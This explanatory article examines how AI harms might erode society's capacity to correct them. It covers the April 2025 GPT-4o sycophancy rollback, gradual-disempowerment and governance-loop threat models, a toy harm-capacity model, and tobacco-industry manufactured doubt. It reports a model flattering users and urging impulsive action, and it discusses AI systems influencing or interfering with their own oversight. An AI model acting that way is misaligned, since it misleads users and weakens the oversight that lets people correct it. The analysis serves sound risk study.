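# AI harms that erode society's capacity to correct them

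## How harmful products get corrected, and how AI might prevent it

The erosion of correction capacity is a proposed risk from artificial intelligence (AI), in which the harm done by AI products could also weaken the institutions and habits a society would normally use to notice and end that harm. Many harmful consumer products reach the market before anyone knows how harmful they are, and societies deal with them afterwards. Someone notices injuries, researchers trace them to a cause, the public comes to believe the researchers, and lawmakers, courts or buyers act. If AI disrupted that process badly enough, a harm could persist even though most people wanted it gone.

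### The correction process

Spelled out, the sequence has six steps:

1. People notice the harm.
2. Researchers who are independent of the maker find its cause.
3. The public comes to believe the finding.
4. Lawmakers, regulators or courts act on it.
5. Officials enforce the decision.
6. Users are able to leave the product.

Together these make up the correction process. Correction capacity is how fast and how reliably the process reduces a harm once the harm exists.

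Real cases skip steps or take them out of order, and they are usually slow. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined medicines that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn over side effects. The median gap between the first published report of a reaction and the first withdrawal in any country was six years, or three years for drugs launched after 1960. In 71% of cases the decision rested on case reports, which are doctors' accounts of individual patients, with little formal research into the cause. Only 9% of the drugs were withdrawn worldwide, and 39% were withdrawn in only one country. Drugs whose side effects were reported earlier were not withdrawn any faster afterwards, which suggests that noticing a harm and acting on it are separate abilities.

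Medicines generally need a licence before sale and have their own regulators. If years of delay are normal even for harmful medicines, a slow response to an AI harm would not by itself be a sign of anything new.

### A correction that took five days

Correction can also be very fast. In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The fault was sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

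OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday 25 April. By Sunday its staff could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 29 April that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery and growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives. Many people were in a position to notice the problem, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly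 users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement that OpenAI published on the night of 29 April.

The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But a trial with a small number of users went well, none of the pre-release checks measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

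The correction was impressively fast, but it skipped most of the difficult steps. No independent researcher found the cause, because only OpenAI could see the reward signals, and outsiders have to take the company's word for the diagnosis. No legislature or court took part. OpenAI only had to change what ran on its own servers, and nobody had to give up ChatGPT to escape the harm. Most importantly, the company wanted to fix the problem. Correcting a harm that its maker profited from, or one that took years to show in people's lives, would have required the steps that this case skipped.

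A company normally relies on its users' reactions to find faults, but here the measured reactions favored the faulty version. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) treats the episode as a symptom of a standing pressure on developers, who often measure a conversation's success by user satisfaction because much of dialogue has no correct answer to check against. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems of model behavior block a release, changes that may catch the next such update but don't remove that pressure.

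### Four mechanisms

AI might damage the correction process in four broad ways: people could come to depend on the product, regulators and courts could be captured, the public could become worse at working out what is true, and AI systems could influence their own oversight.

Users or institutions are dependent on a product when they cannot give it up without serious loss, even if they judge it harmful. Dependence weakens the last step of correction, users' ability to leave. It can also impede political action, an earlier step, because a legislature will hesitate to ban something that hospitals or voters rely on. OpenAI wrote in its post-mortem that many people "now depend on our models", but heavy use is dependence in this sense only if leaving would cause the user serious loss. Governments can be dependent too. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that most countries cannot train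 the most advanced models themselves and so in effect rent them from a few developers.

Regulatory capture means that a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) gives the strongest form of the idea, arguing that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Its examples are industries that wanted regulation, such as airlines, whose regulator kept new rivals out. Firms can also weaken the rules or their enforcement, which *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) calls corrosive capture. This form is more worrying for the correction of harms. One tool the book mentions is preemption, in which a national rule overrides state rules on the same subject. Capture damages the fourth and fifth steps, action and enforcement.

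Public epistemics are the shared ways a society finds out what is true and comes to agree on it. Damage to them would make it harder to notice a harm, research it and convince the public of it. In January 2024, automated phone calls using a synthetic version of President Biden's voice told an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary election. The calls cost almost nothing to make, but tracing them took an investigation across several states. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues use the case to argue that a fake can do damage even if it fools people only briefly, because each one takes up fact-checkers' time.

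Finally, AI systems could influence their own oversight once developers and regulators use AI to test other AI systems, sort evidence or review complaints. This would mainly make it harder to find the causes of harm and enforce rules. For example, if an agency uses a model to sort public comments on a proposed AI rule, the model helps decide whose comments get attention. If someone challenges the result, a court can question an official under oath, but no one yet has a reliable way to confirm that the reasoning a model displays is what produced its answer.

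### Obstruction and unintended erosion

Some of this damage would be deliberate. Manufactured doubt is an effort to delay action by making strong evidence of harm look disputed. The standard case is the tobacco industry's campaign, which delayed correction for decades but didn't prevent it. Capture is also deliberate, at least as Carpenter and Moss define it. Under their definition, regulation must move repeatedly away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. A regulator's mistake that happens to please the industry doesn't count as capture.

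Other damage would have no author. Thousands of people might use a chatbot to write comments on a proposed rule, each comment sensible and lawful, and the agency might drown in them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think that institutions could lose the ability to function in this way even if every AI system behaved exactly as its developers and users wished. (The literature on gradual disempowerment makes a broader argument of this kind, about people losing influence as AI takes over more of a society's work.)

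A firm that obstructs correction on purpose tends to leave memos that can serve as evidence, and a judge can order it to stop. If society's capacity to correct harms erodes without anyone intending it, the erosion has to be measured from trends, and there may be nobody to sue.

### Delay, disabling and the three tests

A harm delays correction when correction still comes, but late, and disables it when the harm has damaged the process so badly that correction no longer comes. Carpenter and Moss draw a similar line between weak capture, where an industry's influence makes regulation worse but the public still gains from having it, and strong capture, where the public would do better with no regulation or a completely new system. In the conclusion to the same volume, they write that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and that they suspect strong capture is far less common.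 Disabling may likewise be far less common than delay, though nobody has counted the cases.

Delay and disabling are hard to tell apart while events are still under way. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier review by the team that studied the 462 medicines, found a gap of 56 years between the first reported death from phenobarbital, in 1929, and the drug's withdrawal in Sweden in 1985. An observer in 1980 who judged only by the length of the wait could have concluded that correction was never coming. But both reviews leave out harmful drugs that no country ever withdrew, so they can show how long delay lasts but cannot show that disabling is rare.

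To claim that a harm disables correction, one therefore has to show that the harm itself causes the loss of capacity, that the loss is large enough to stop correction, and that no other channel for correction is left.

It matters whether AI caused the loss of capacity, because agencies can lose staff and the public can lose trust for unrelated reasons. In those cases the remedy is to repair the agencies, and withdrawing the AI product would not restore what was lost. A disabling harm would instead create a loop in which more harm reduces society's capacity to correct it, which allows more harm. Lobbying is a borderline case. It fits this loop if the firm earns its money from the harmful use, since it can then lobby harder as the harm grows, but not if the firm pays for lobbying out of general revenue.

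The question of size matters because the process works even when parts of it are weak. Regulators withdrew most of those 462 medicines without waiting for formal studies, so weakening research does not automatically stop correction. Business influence over politics does not automatically stop it either. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese argue that Stigler exaggerated the power of business, citing the consumer and environmental movements, which brought in extensive regulation despite industry's opposition.

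When a legislature is blocked, courts, buyers, foreign regulators and sometimes the firm itself can still correct a harmful product, as with GPT-4o. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, would rely mostly on courts. He argues that general law on injury, fraud and contract already covers harms from new technology, and that large firms are most likely to shape statutes written for a particular technology. If he is right, capture of a legislature does less damage than it seems to, because an injured person can sue without any new law. But even if existing law covers these harms, courts may act slowly, and plaintiffs may be unable to prove what happened inside a proprietary model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reject the still more optimistic view that societies will adapt to AI as they did to the printing press and the internet. They argue that AI may leave years for an adjustment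 that used to have decades. Their forecast bears more directly on whether AI delays correction than on whether it disables society's capacity for it.

A product can therefore do great harm, and its maker can lobby hard, without the case meeting any of the three tests. Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, explains part of the reason in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*: "Lobbying is observable; influence is not." To show influence, one has to estimate what the regulator would have done if nobody had lobbied. A bad outcome is not proof of influence, since laziness, shortsightedness and incompetence also produce bad policy. In his hypothetical example, an industry persuades a regulator to adopt rules costing it billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The lobbying worked, but the rules still impose billions in costs on the industry, so correction has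 happened, though it is weaker than it might have been.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theoretical arguments can show that a mechanism is coherent and what conditions it requires, but not that it is operating or how strongly. Historical documents can establish intent and show how long obstruction delayed the correction of an earlier product. They don't show whether AI resembles that product. Experiments can isolate cause and effect in individual users, usually over days or weeks. Usage data and polls cover far more people but don't establish cause. Tests of AI systems show what a model does under conditions the testers chose, including whether it interferes with a check on its own behavior, but are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

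The political record of spending, votes, and rules that passed or failed is direct evidence of whether legislatures still act, but researchers must infer influence from it, which raises the difficulty Coglianese describes. Court records can show what a company knew, which the other kinds of record usually can't, because outsiders get to read internal documents that a party must hand over in discovery, a stage of a lawsuit. A lawsuit that ends in an enforced judgment also shows that at least one channel for correction was open. A failed suit is much weaker evidence that the channel was closed, since the plaintiff may only have had a poor case.

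## Theoretical arguments that AI harm can disable its own correction

Writers on AI have proposed several ways in which AI harm could weaken society's ability to correct it, allowing the harm to grow. They differ on whether this would happen through the economy's need for workers, the procedures of government, or the skills of the people who staff courts and universities. Their arguments rest mainly on reasoning about incentives and costs, with some support from historical cases, so it helps to consider each premise separately, since any of them could be false.

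### When societies stop needing people

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose influence over their own societies bit by bit, as AI takes over their work, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply it to the economy, culture and the state. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
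2. People keep these systems in line partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought.
3. AI will become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost all of this work, and firms and states that refuse to substitute will lose out to those that do.
4. The three systems influence one another, so a loss of human influence in one will spread to the others.
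5. Therefore people could permanently lose the power to steer any of them, and in the worst case the power to meet their own basic needs.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. A government funded by taxes on its citizens has a reason to keep them productive, and it needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil revenue or similar income and can ignore their citizens more easily than states that rely on taxing them. If taxes on AI profits replaced taxes on wages, other governments would be in a similar position. Elections might continue, and a legislature might still debate banning a harmful AI product, but the state would lose less by ignoring what voters wanted.

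This argument includes a smaller feedback loop that directly affects correction. A firm that replaces workers with AI becomes richer, spends some of the money on influencing policy and public opinion (for example, through election spending), and so obtains rules and attitudes that let it replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both governments and culture. Because that campaign ended in correction, it is evidence only that such influence can delay correction. To show that the loop can't be broken, the argument has to rely on the possibility that AI, unlike cigarettes, will replace the workers, taxpayers and soldiers on whom governments rely.

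Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the three systems will keep each other in check, as a state does when it regulates a market. This is partly because the same incentives to replace people act on all three at once, and partly because fixing one system can damage another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state responds by taxing AI firms and paying everyone an income. Citizens keep their purchasing power, but they now depend on the state for money while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. This moves the problem from the economy to politics. People might also fail to notice the problem, because in the milder version of the scenario the economy grows quickly and they become richer in absolute terms, even as their share of economic influence shrinks.

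In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress and count only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they leave out people's tendency to interpret what is happening to them, organize and fight back. English textile workers, for example, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. More recently, the Writers Guild of America struck for protective rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers whom AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organize better than earlier groups did. He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it, because the European Union, China and the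 United States have such different institutions. If he is right, one of them could correct a harm that the others left alone, much as single countries have withdrawn drugs that stayed on sale elsewhere.

This is a good objection to any claim that the slide would be smooth or inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of trusting in self-correction because the societies we can study are the ones that survived. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. He also expects some people to organize in defense of AI, since workers and firms that make their living from it would have reason to. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and they think a state with enough AI could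 predict unrest and stop it early, a possibility that Jedlička thinks they treat too briefly.

The other objection is to the first premise. Kulveit and colleagues call present societal systems "fairly aligned" with human interests, a claim they soften in a footnote but do little to establish. Institutions may have been serving people badly, and the public may have been losing its influence over events, well before chatbots. If so, some of the lost capacity would have causes other than AI, and the case for blaming AI would be weaker. But institutions would also have less capacity to spare, so less pressure from AI might be enough to make them fail.

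### Where the governance loop can break

Kulveit and colleagues' full argument depends on AI displacing a great deal of human work, which hasn't happened yet. In a March 2026 working draft, *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues make a narrower argument that depends only on changes in cost. They treat government as a loop with three stages. In the input stage, citizens submit votes, complaints, comments and lawsuits. In the processing stage, legislatures, courts and agencies turn these into decisions. In the feedback stage, officials publish the decisions and their reasons, so that people can understand and challenge them and decide what to submit next.

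Their first premise is that government can correct its mistakes only while the stages stay connected, so that input affects decisions and the published reasons are clear enough to contest. Their second is that AI makes text, arguments and decisions much easier to produce, while people still have limited attention for reading and checking them. They conclude that the stages can become disconnected even if every AI output is accurate and harmless, and that society would then be less able to govern AI along with everything else. The draft contains seven threat models, or specific ways this could happen. Four concern the narrowing of public debate, the hardening of private beliefs, the transfer of value judgments to AI developers, and the concentration of power. The other three concern more direct effects on the correction process.

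One argument is that AI can overload public agencies. Writing to an agency used to take effort, which kept the volume down to what its staff could read. This limit was already fragile. After the 2020 US election, activists flooded local offices with requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. AI removes most of the remaining effort, and in many settings the agency must by law process whatever arrives. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe the result as a congestion game, in which each person does better by sending more but everybody ends up with a slower channel. Checking identities doesn't solve the problem. Officials have long taken a well-argued letter as a rough sign that the writer knew and cared about the subject, but a real citizen can now produce one with a chatbot without knowing or caring about it.

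The agency's defenses also have drawbacks. A strict filter rejects genuine citizens, while a loose one fails to stop the flood of submissions. Fees and complicated forms reduce the volume by keeping out people with less money or time. The draft suggests that, in the extreme case, agencies might ask to be released from the duty to respond at all. Only that last step would disable correction through this channel, while everything before it causes delay, sometimes combined with unfairness.

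A second threat is that information channels become flooded. Someone who wants to correct a false claim has to find its variants, trace their source, check the facts, write a reply and push it through the same crowded channels as the original. In March 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to surrender. It was poorly made and quickly exposed, but the Ukrainian government still had to divert attention to it in the first weeks of an invasion. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that this case came before general-purpose AI tools were widespread, and they use it only to illustrate how much less effort it takes to make a fake than to answer it. They also argue that when platforms receive more material than people can review, they rank it by signals such as watch time, which are easy to manipulate. The truth may then fail to become common knowledge in time for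 anyone to act, even if anyone who looks for it can find it.

Their cases show that correction now takes more effort, but they don't show that it fails. Ukraine refuted the video, and during the COVID-19 pandemic some agencies answered hoaxes within minutes with accurate, funny posts. Whether such quick replies would work against a far larger volume of hoaxes is unknown.

The third threat is unauditable authority, which blocks its own correction more directly than the others because the product that causes the harm can also hide the evidence of it. A model's stated reasoning is hard to verify, and the number of decisions makes oversight harder still. Appeals and audits were designed for caseworkers who handle hundreds of decisions, whereas an AI system can make millions. An agency could use more AI to check those decisions, but at some point a person has to understand and trust the checker.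 Trade secrets and contracts can also keep investigators away from a model even when they have the tools to examine it. These obstacles make it hard for citizens to contest government decisions and for regulators to prove what a company did.

How much opacity hinders correction depends on how much proof is required. Regulators might act on a pattern of bad outcomes from an AI system even if nobody could explain how it works, much as they have withdrawn drugs based on case reports. Opacity is a greater obstacle where the law requires proof of how or why a company made a decision.

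None of these three failures closes every channel for correction, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that concentrated power could. In the past, they say, people who lost influence in one area could often recover it through another. For example, when the rich captured a government, the threat of unrest could restore some balance. AI could weaken ordinary people's economic, political, military and ideological leverage at the same time, leaving them no other leverage to compensate with. They acknowledge that the military part is still mostly in development. They answer the view that societies will simply adapt with their point about speed and with the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that if AI concentrates profits, it also erodes the political and organizational capacity that adaptation would require. Acemoglu's argument answers that view only if the erosion is strong enough, and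 the draft does not estimate its strength.

The same draft contains an example of the process working, in which people noticed an AI harm, agreed on a response and legislated, using AI to do it faster. In 2024, fake advertisements impersonating public figures were spreading on social media in Taiwan. The authorities brought together 447 randomly chosen citizens in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. The citizens favored making platforms liable and requiring labels on unsigned advertisements. A law passed with support from several parties, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year, though a before-and-after figure can't show how much of the fall was due to the law.

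### When separate harms make each other worse

Damage to correction need not start with institutions at all. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes how it could follow from ordinary harms that pile up. (A polycrisis is a set of crises that together do more damage than they would separately.) He assumes that many people and institutions continue to share power, that change stays slow enough for humans to engage with, and that nobody builds an AI agent with limitless aims. On those fairly mild assumptions he makes three claims:

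1. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and greater inequality.
2. These harms will interact, so that together they are much worse than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total could be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Bales supports the second claim, the one that matters for correction capacity, by arguing that some harms reduce a society's ability to respond to any problem. Inequality and unemployment can produce unrest, which weakens the state. Responding to attacks and accidents uses up money and staff, as COVID-19 did in Britain, where at peak times the health system had little capacity left for anything else. Rich people can pay to avoid many harms, for example by using private hospitals, so the people with the most power to act may have the least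 reason to. Disinformation makes it harder for a society to agree that it has a problem.

The argument that AI harms can use up institutions' money and staff time is probably the easiest of these to believe, because it doesn't require anyone to act maliciously or any institution to become corrupt or foolish. A regulator that spends the year on AI-assisted fraud has less time to investigate chatbots' effects on children.

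Harms can interact, however, without growing indefinitely. Bales notes in a footnote that feedback loops are most worrying when the effect shrinks slowly, or not at all, on each pass. Suppose disinformation causes unemployment, which makes people more receptive to disinformation, and each pass adds half as much harm as the one before. The total harm then levels off at twice the original. If each pass adds as much as the last, the total grows without limit. Bales's second claim would be true in both cases, but only unlimited growth could disable correction.

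Bales also deliberately leaves out reasons for optimism, because he wants to know how things might go badly wrong. His footnotes mention some of them: a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms, AI might make government more capable, and disinformation campaigns have plausibly had little effect on election results so far. His stated aim is to show that the scenario deserves further study, and his argument does show that. An estimate of how likely the scenario is would have to account for what he leaves out.

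### When institutions lose their skills

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Hartzog and Silbey (2025), two law professors at Boston University, conclude that current AI systems are "a death sentence for civic institutions". They discuss the rule of law, universities and the free press, which provide much of society's capacity to correct harms. They start from the premise that such institutions stay legitimate and adapt to new problems through expertise, accountable decisions and working relationships among people. They then argue that the design of AI systems undermines all three by eroding expertise, cutting decisions short and isolating people from one another.

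The claim about expertise has the clearest mechanism. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the authors think that handing mental work to AI disrupts the "structured transfer of knowledge and know-how" that keeps an institution competent. In an interview for Lawfare, Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog (2026) discussed how AI can undermine expertise whether or not it is accurate. For example, if a safety agency's AI drafts are good, its junior staff might stop learning to write reviews themselves. Some years later the agency would have no senior staff who could catch a bad draft, and nobody would notice the loss until the agency needed the skill.

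*Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026) reports Hartzog and Silbey's view that in most instances the AI is doing exactly what its makers intended, so catching misuse would not prevent the damage. It is less clear whether they think anything could. In a response to their article, Andrew Perlman interprets them as saying that the flaws are built into the technology and that better governance cannot fix them, according to the abstract in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*. Yet the article's closing warning, which appears in the Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), is about what will happen "without rules to mitigate" the spread of AI. If rules could help, legislatures can still correct the problem, and the argument is a warning against delay. If rules couldn't help, Hartzog and Silbey would be claiming that the damage is beyond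 correction. To support that claim, they would have to show both that AI's design tends to erode expertise and that the erosion happens faster than institutions can train people and protect their skills.

### A model of harm and correction capacity

All of these arguments depend on how strongly harm reduces society's capacity to correct it. A small model, created for this reference as an illustration and using invented numbers, makes this point precise.

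Let H be the amount of harm present, in arbitrary units. New harm arrives at a steady rate of g units a year, and the correction process removes a fraction C of the existing harm each year, so C stands for correction capacity:

change in H per year = g − C × H

Harm stops changing when removal equals arrival, which happens at H = g/C.

Suppose first that harm has no effect on capacity. With C fixed at 0.05 and g = 7.5, harm settles at 7.5/0.05 = 150. This level is stable because correction removes more than 7.5 units a year when harm is above it and fewer when harm is below it. A capacity of 0.2 would have held harm at 37.5. In this case, which corresponds to delay, weak correction allows more harm, but the harm does not grow without limit.

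Now suppose that harm erodes capacity, with C = 0.2 − 0.001H. The figure 0.001 is the erosion term: each extra unit of harm lowers the yearly removal rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Harm stops changing when

(0.2 − 0.001H) × H = 7.5

Multiplying out and rearranging gives H² − 200H + 7,500 = 0, or (H − 50)(H − 150) = 0. The solutions are 50, which is a stable level, and 150, which is a tipping point. Between them, the process removes harm faster than it arrives. At H = 100, for example, it removes 10 units a year while 7.5 arrive, so harm falls back toward 50. Above 150, harm arrives faster than the process removes it. At H = 160, capacity is down to 0.04 and the process removes only 6.4 units a year, so harm grows, which reduces capacity further. When H reaches 200, capacity is zero, and from then on the process removes no harm.

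Yearly removal at harm level H equals 10 − 0.001(H − 100)², which is never more than 10. If g, the amount of new harm arriving each year, is above 10, arrival exceeds removal at every level of harm and there is no stable level. This is the case in which harm disables its own correction. In general, the largest g that removal can match is the square of the starting capacity divided by four times the erosion term, here 0.2²/(4 × 0.001) = 10.

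In both versions, capacity is 0.05 when harm is at 150. Harm is stable at that level in the first version, but in the second it is the threshold above which harm keeps growing. An observer who measured harm and capacity in a single year could not tell which version described their society without knowing how capacity changes with harm. Watching for a few more years might not help much. With g = 10.5, just over the limit, harm takes about 65 years to climb from 80 to 120, and for most of that time it would look as if it had levelled off.

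The objections to the verbal arguments can be expressed as changes to the model. If institutions were already weak before AI, the starting capacity is lower. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.17 lowers the largest g at which harm can stabilize from 10 to about 7.2, so harm no longer stabilizes at 7.5 units a year, as it would in the healthier society. Jedlička's objection implies that the erosion term may have the wrong sign, because harm provokes people into organizing. With C = 0.2 + 0.001H and g = 7.5, harm settles at about 32, lower than if nobody had reacted, and no value of g makes it grow without limit.

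A correction channel that harm cannot damage also makes a large difference. Suppose foreign regulators keep capacity from ever falling below 0.05. At g = 12, harm in the eroding society had no stable level, but with this floor it settles at 240. That is a lot of harm, but correction still works, so anyone arguing that harm disables correction has to show that no other channel is left.

Theory can show that the loop is possible. New harm and a large enough erosion term are sufficient to produce a tipping point, even without a conspiracy or superhuman AI. But the result depends on the size of the erosion term, which nobody has measured for AI. If the term were a hundredth of its assumed strength, with g = 7.5 and a starting capacity of 0.2, the loop would hardly matter, because harm would settle at about 37.6 instead of the 37.5 it would reach with no erosion. To estimate the term, researchers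 would have to compare how quickly societies deal with similar problems at low and high levels of AI harm, and rule out other reasons why one society might be slower than another.

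## What tobacco documents and court findings show about manufactured doubt

The tobacco industry's defense of the cigarette is the best-documented case of companies obstructing the correction of a harm their own product caused. It offers evidence about how badly a harm can damage the process meant to end it, a question theory leaves open. The companies tried for decades to damage that process and recorded their efforts in memos and plans. Lawsuits and leaks have made a large archive of these documents public, and a court has tested much of it. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major American cigarette companies had run a racketeering enterprise, in this case an organized pattern of fraud against smokers. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit upheld most of her decision in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009), which also summarizes the evidence.

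### From the laboratory to the Frank Statement

The correction process worked fairly well at first. In 1939, surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper associating smoking with lung cancer, and an article in *The Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By late 1953, newspapers were also reporting on experiments in which tobacco tar gave mice cancer. The tobacco companies began their joint campaign when findings like these reached the public.

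In mid-December 1953 the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, as PBS's *A Council of War* describes. They turned to Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the country. Its head, John W. Hill, had given up smoking in the early 1940s for his health. Brandt (2007) reports in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* that Hill thought advertising could not restore confidence, because everyone knows advertisers are self-interested, whereas scientists had a reputation for being disinterested. He and his colleagues considered attacking researchers personally or assuring the public that cigarettes were safe, but dismissed both as shortsighted. They concluded that the industry should take control of the science instead. Hill's staff began by looking for scientists who already doubted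 the link between smoking and cancer or had another theory about what causes cancer.

*The sugar industry’s efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* traces many of these methods to sugar companies, which had a research foundation before the tobacco companies did.

On 4 January 1954 tobacco companies and trade associations published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers aimed at an estimated 43 million Americans, according to *Jan. 4, 1954 : TIRC Announced*, which reprints the text. The sponsors acknowledged that professional doctors had done the mouse experiments, but told readers that the results were inconclusive, that authorities disagreed about the cause of lung cancer, and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". They called people's health a responsibility "paramount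 to every other consideration in our business". They promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with a respected scientist in charge and an advisory board of scientists who had no interest in the cigarette business.

The advertisement targeted public belief, the third step of correction. The impression that experts disagreed was enough to give smokers a reason to put off quitting and legislators a reason to put off acting, so the advertisement did not have to convince anyone that smoking was safe.

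### Keeping the question open

The companies held this "open question" position for more than forty years. Hill & Knowlton ran the research committee for them, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research, and the companies also created the Tobacco Institute for lobbying and publicity. According to the D.C. Circuit's summary, the companies put their own executives on the boards of both organizations, despite the independence promised in 1954. The summary also says the two organizations issued misleading press releases and paid for "special projects" that would produce favorable results and expert witnesses for lawsuits.

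Much of the research that the industry paid for may have been sound. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, distinguish between covert studies, which lawyers controlled so that the companies could hide the findings, and widely publicized "distracting" studies of other causes of cancer and heart disease. Peer review does not guard against distracting studies, because they may contain no errors. The industry benefited from their subject matter, since it did not have to refute the research on smoking if it could surround it with research on other causes. This interfered with the second step of correction (finding the cause) as well as the third. One example is the mathematician Theodore Sterling's 1978 article "Does Smoking Kill Workers or Working Kill Smokers?", cited in Trinity College's *Fake News*.

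A 1969 memo from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson contains the best-known statement of the strategy: "Doubt is our product". The author reasoned that doubt was the best means of competing with the facts already in the public's mind. By then the aim was plainly to keep a controversy going, since a company that expected the evidence to clear its product would not have needed one.

In 1977 the heads of seven large tobacco companies extended the arrangement to other countries. They met in England under the code name Operation Berkshire and agreed to keep treating the link between smoking and disease as controversial (Francey and Chapman, *British Medical Journal*, 2000). The companies had good reason to coordinate, because if one of them admitted the harm in one country, regulators and plaintiffs everywhere could quote the admission.

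Skepticism about a scientific finding is not fraud, and the companies said their skepticism was honest. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), their lawyers argued that the pledges in the Frank Statement were not false when made and that the companies had kept them. The government responded by comparing what the companies told the public with what their own staff were writing at the time. The companies publicly denied that smoking had any ill effects while acknowledging internally, as fact, that it caused disease. Without the internal documents, nobody could have made that comparison, and the denials might still look like extreme scientific caution.

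Kessler ruled that the government had failed to prove that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. But she found that they had lied about the health effects of smoking, addiction, their control of nicotine, light cigarettes, marketing to young people and second-hand smoke, and had suppressed research and documents on these subjects.

### Second-hand smoke and the Environmental Protection Agency

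From the 1970s the industry used much the same methods to dispute the risks of second-hand smoke, according to the European Environment Agency. Internal documents in the Kessler case show that the companies believed public opinion on second-hand smoke could determine whether the industry survived. They could defend smoking as a personal choice, but that defense fails if the smoke also kills people nearby. They therefore created another joint body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, to fund studies that would appear independent.

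*Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009) describes the industry's response to one study of second-hand smoke. In May 1990 Stanton Glantz and William Parmley presented an estimate that second-hand smoke killed about 53,000 nonsmokers a year in the United States, 37,000 of them through heart disease. *The New York Times* gave the research a full page. When the newspaper did not print the Tobacco Institute's rebuttal, several members of the Institute's secret program of scientific witnesses wrote in to complain without disclosing their membership. The journal *Circulation* published the research in 1991 and later printed three letters criticizing it. The industry had generated all three, but only one disclosed this. The Institute paid another consultant $3,867 for a letter that the journal rejected.

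To readers of *Circulation*, several scientists appeared to be objecting to a paper independently, which is normally a good reason to doubt it. The letters undermined the second step of correction by making a coordinated response look like the ordinary judgment of other researchers.

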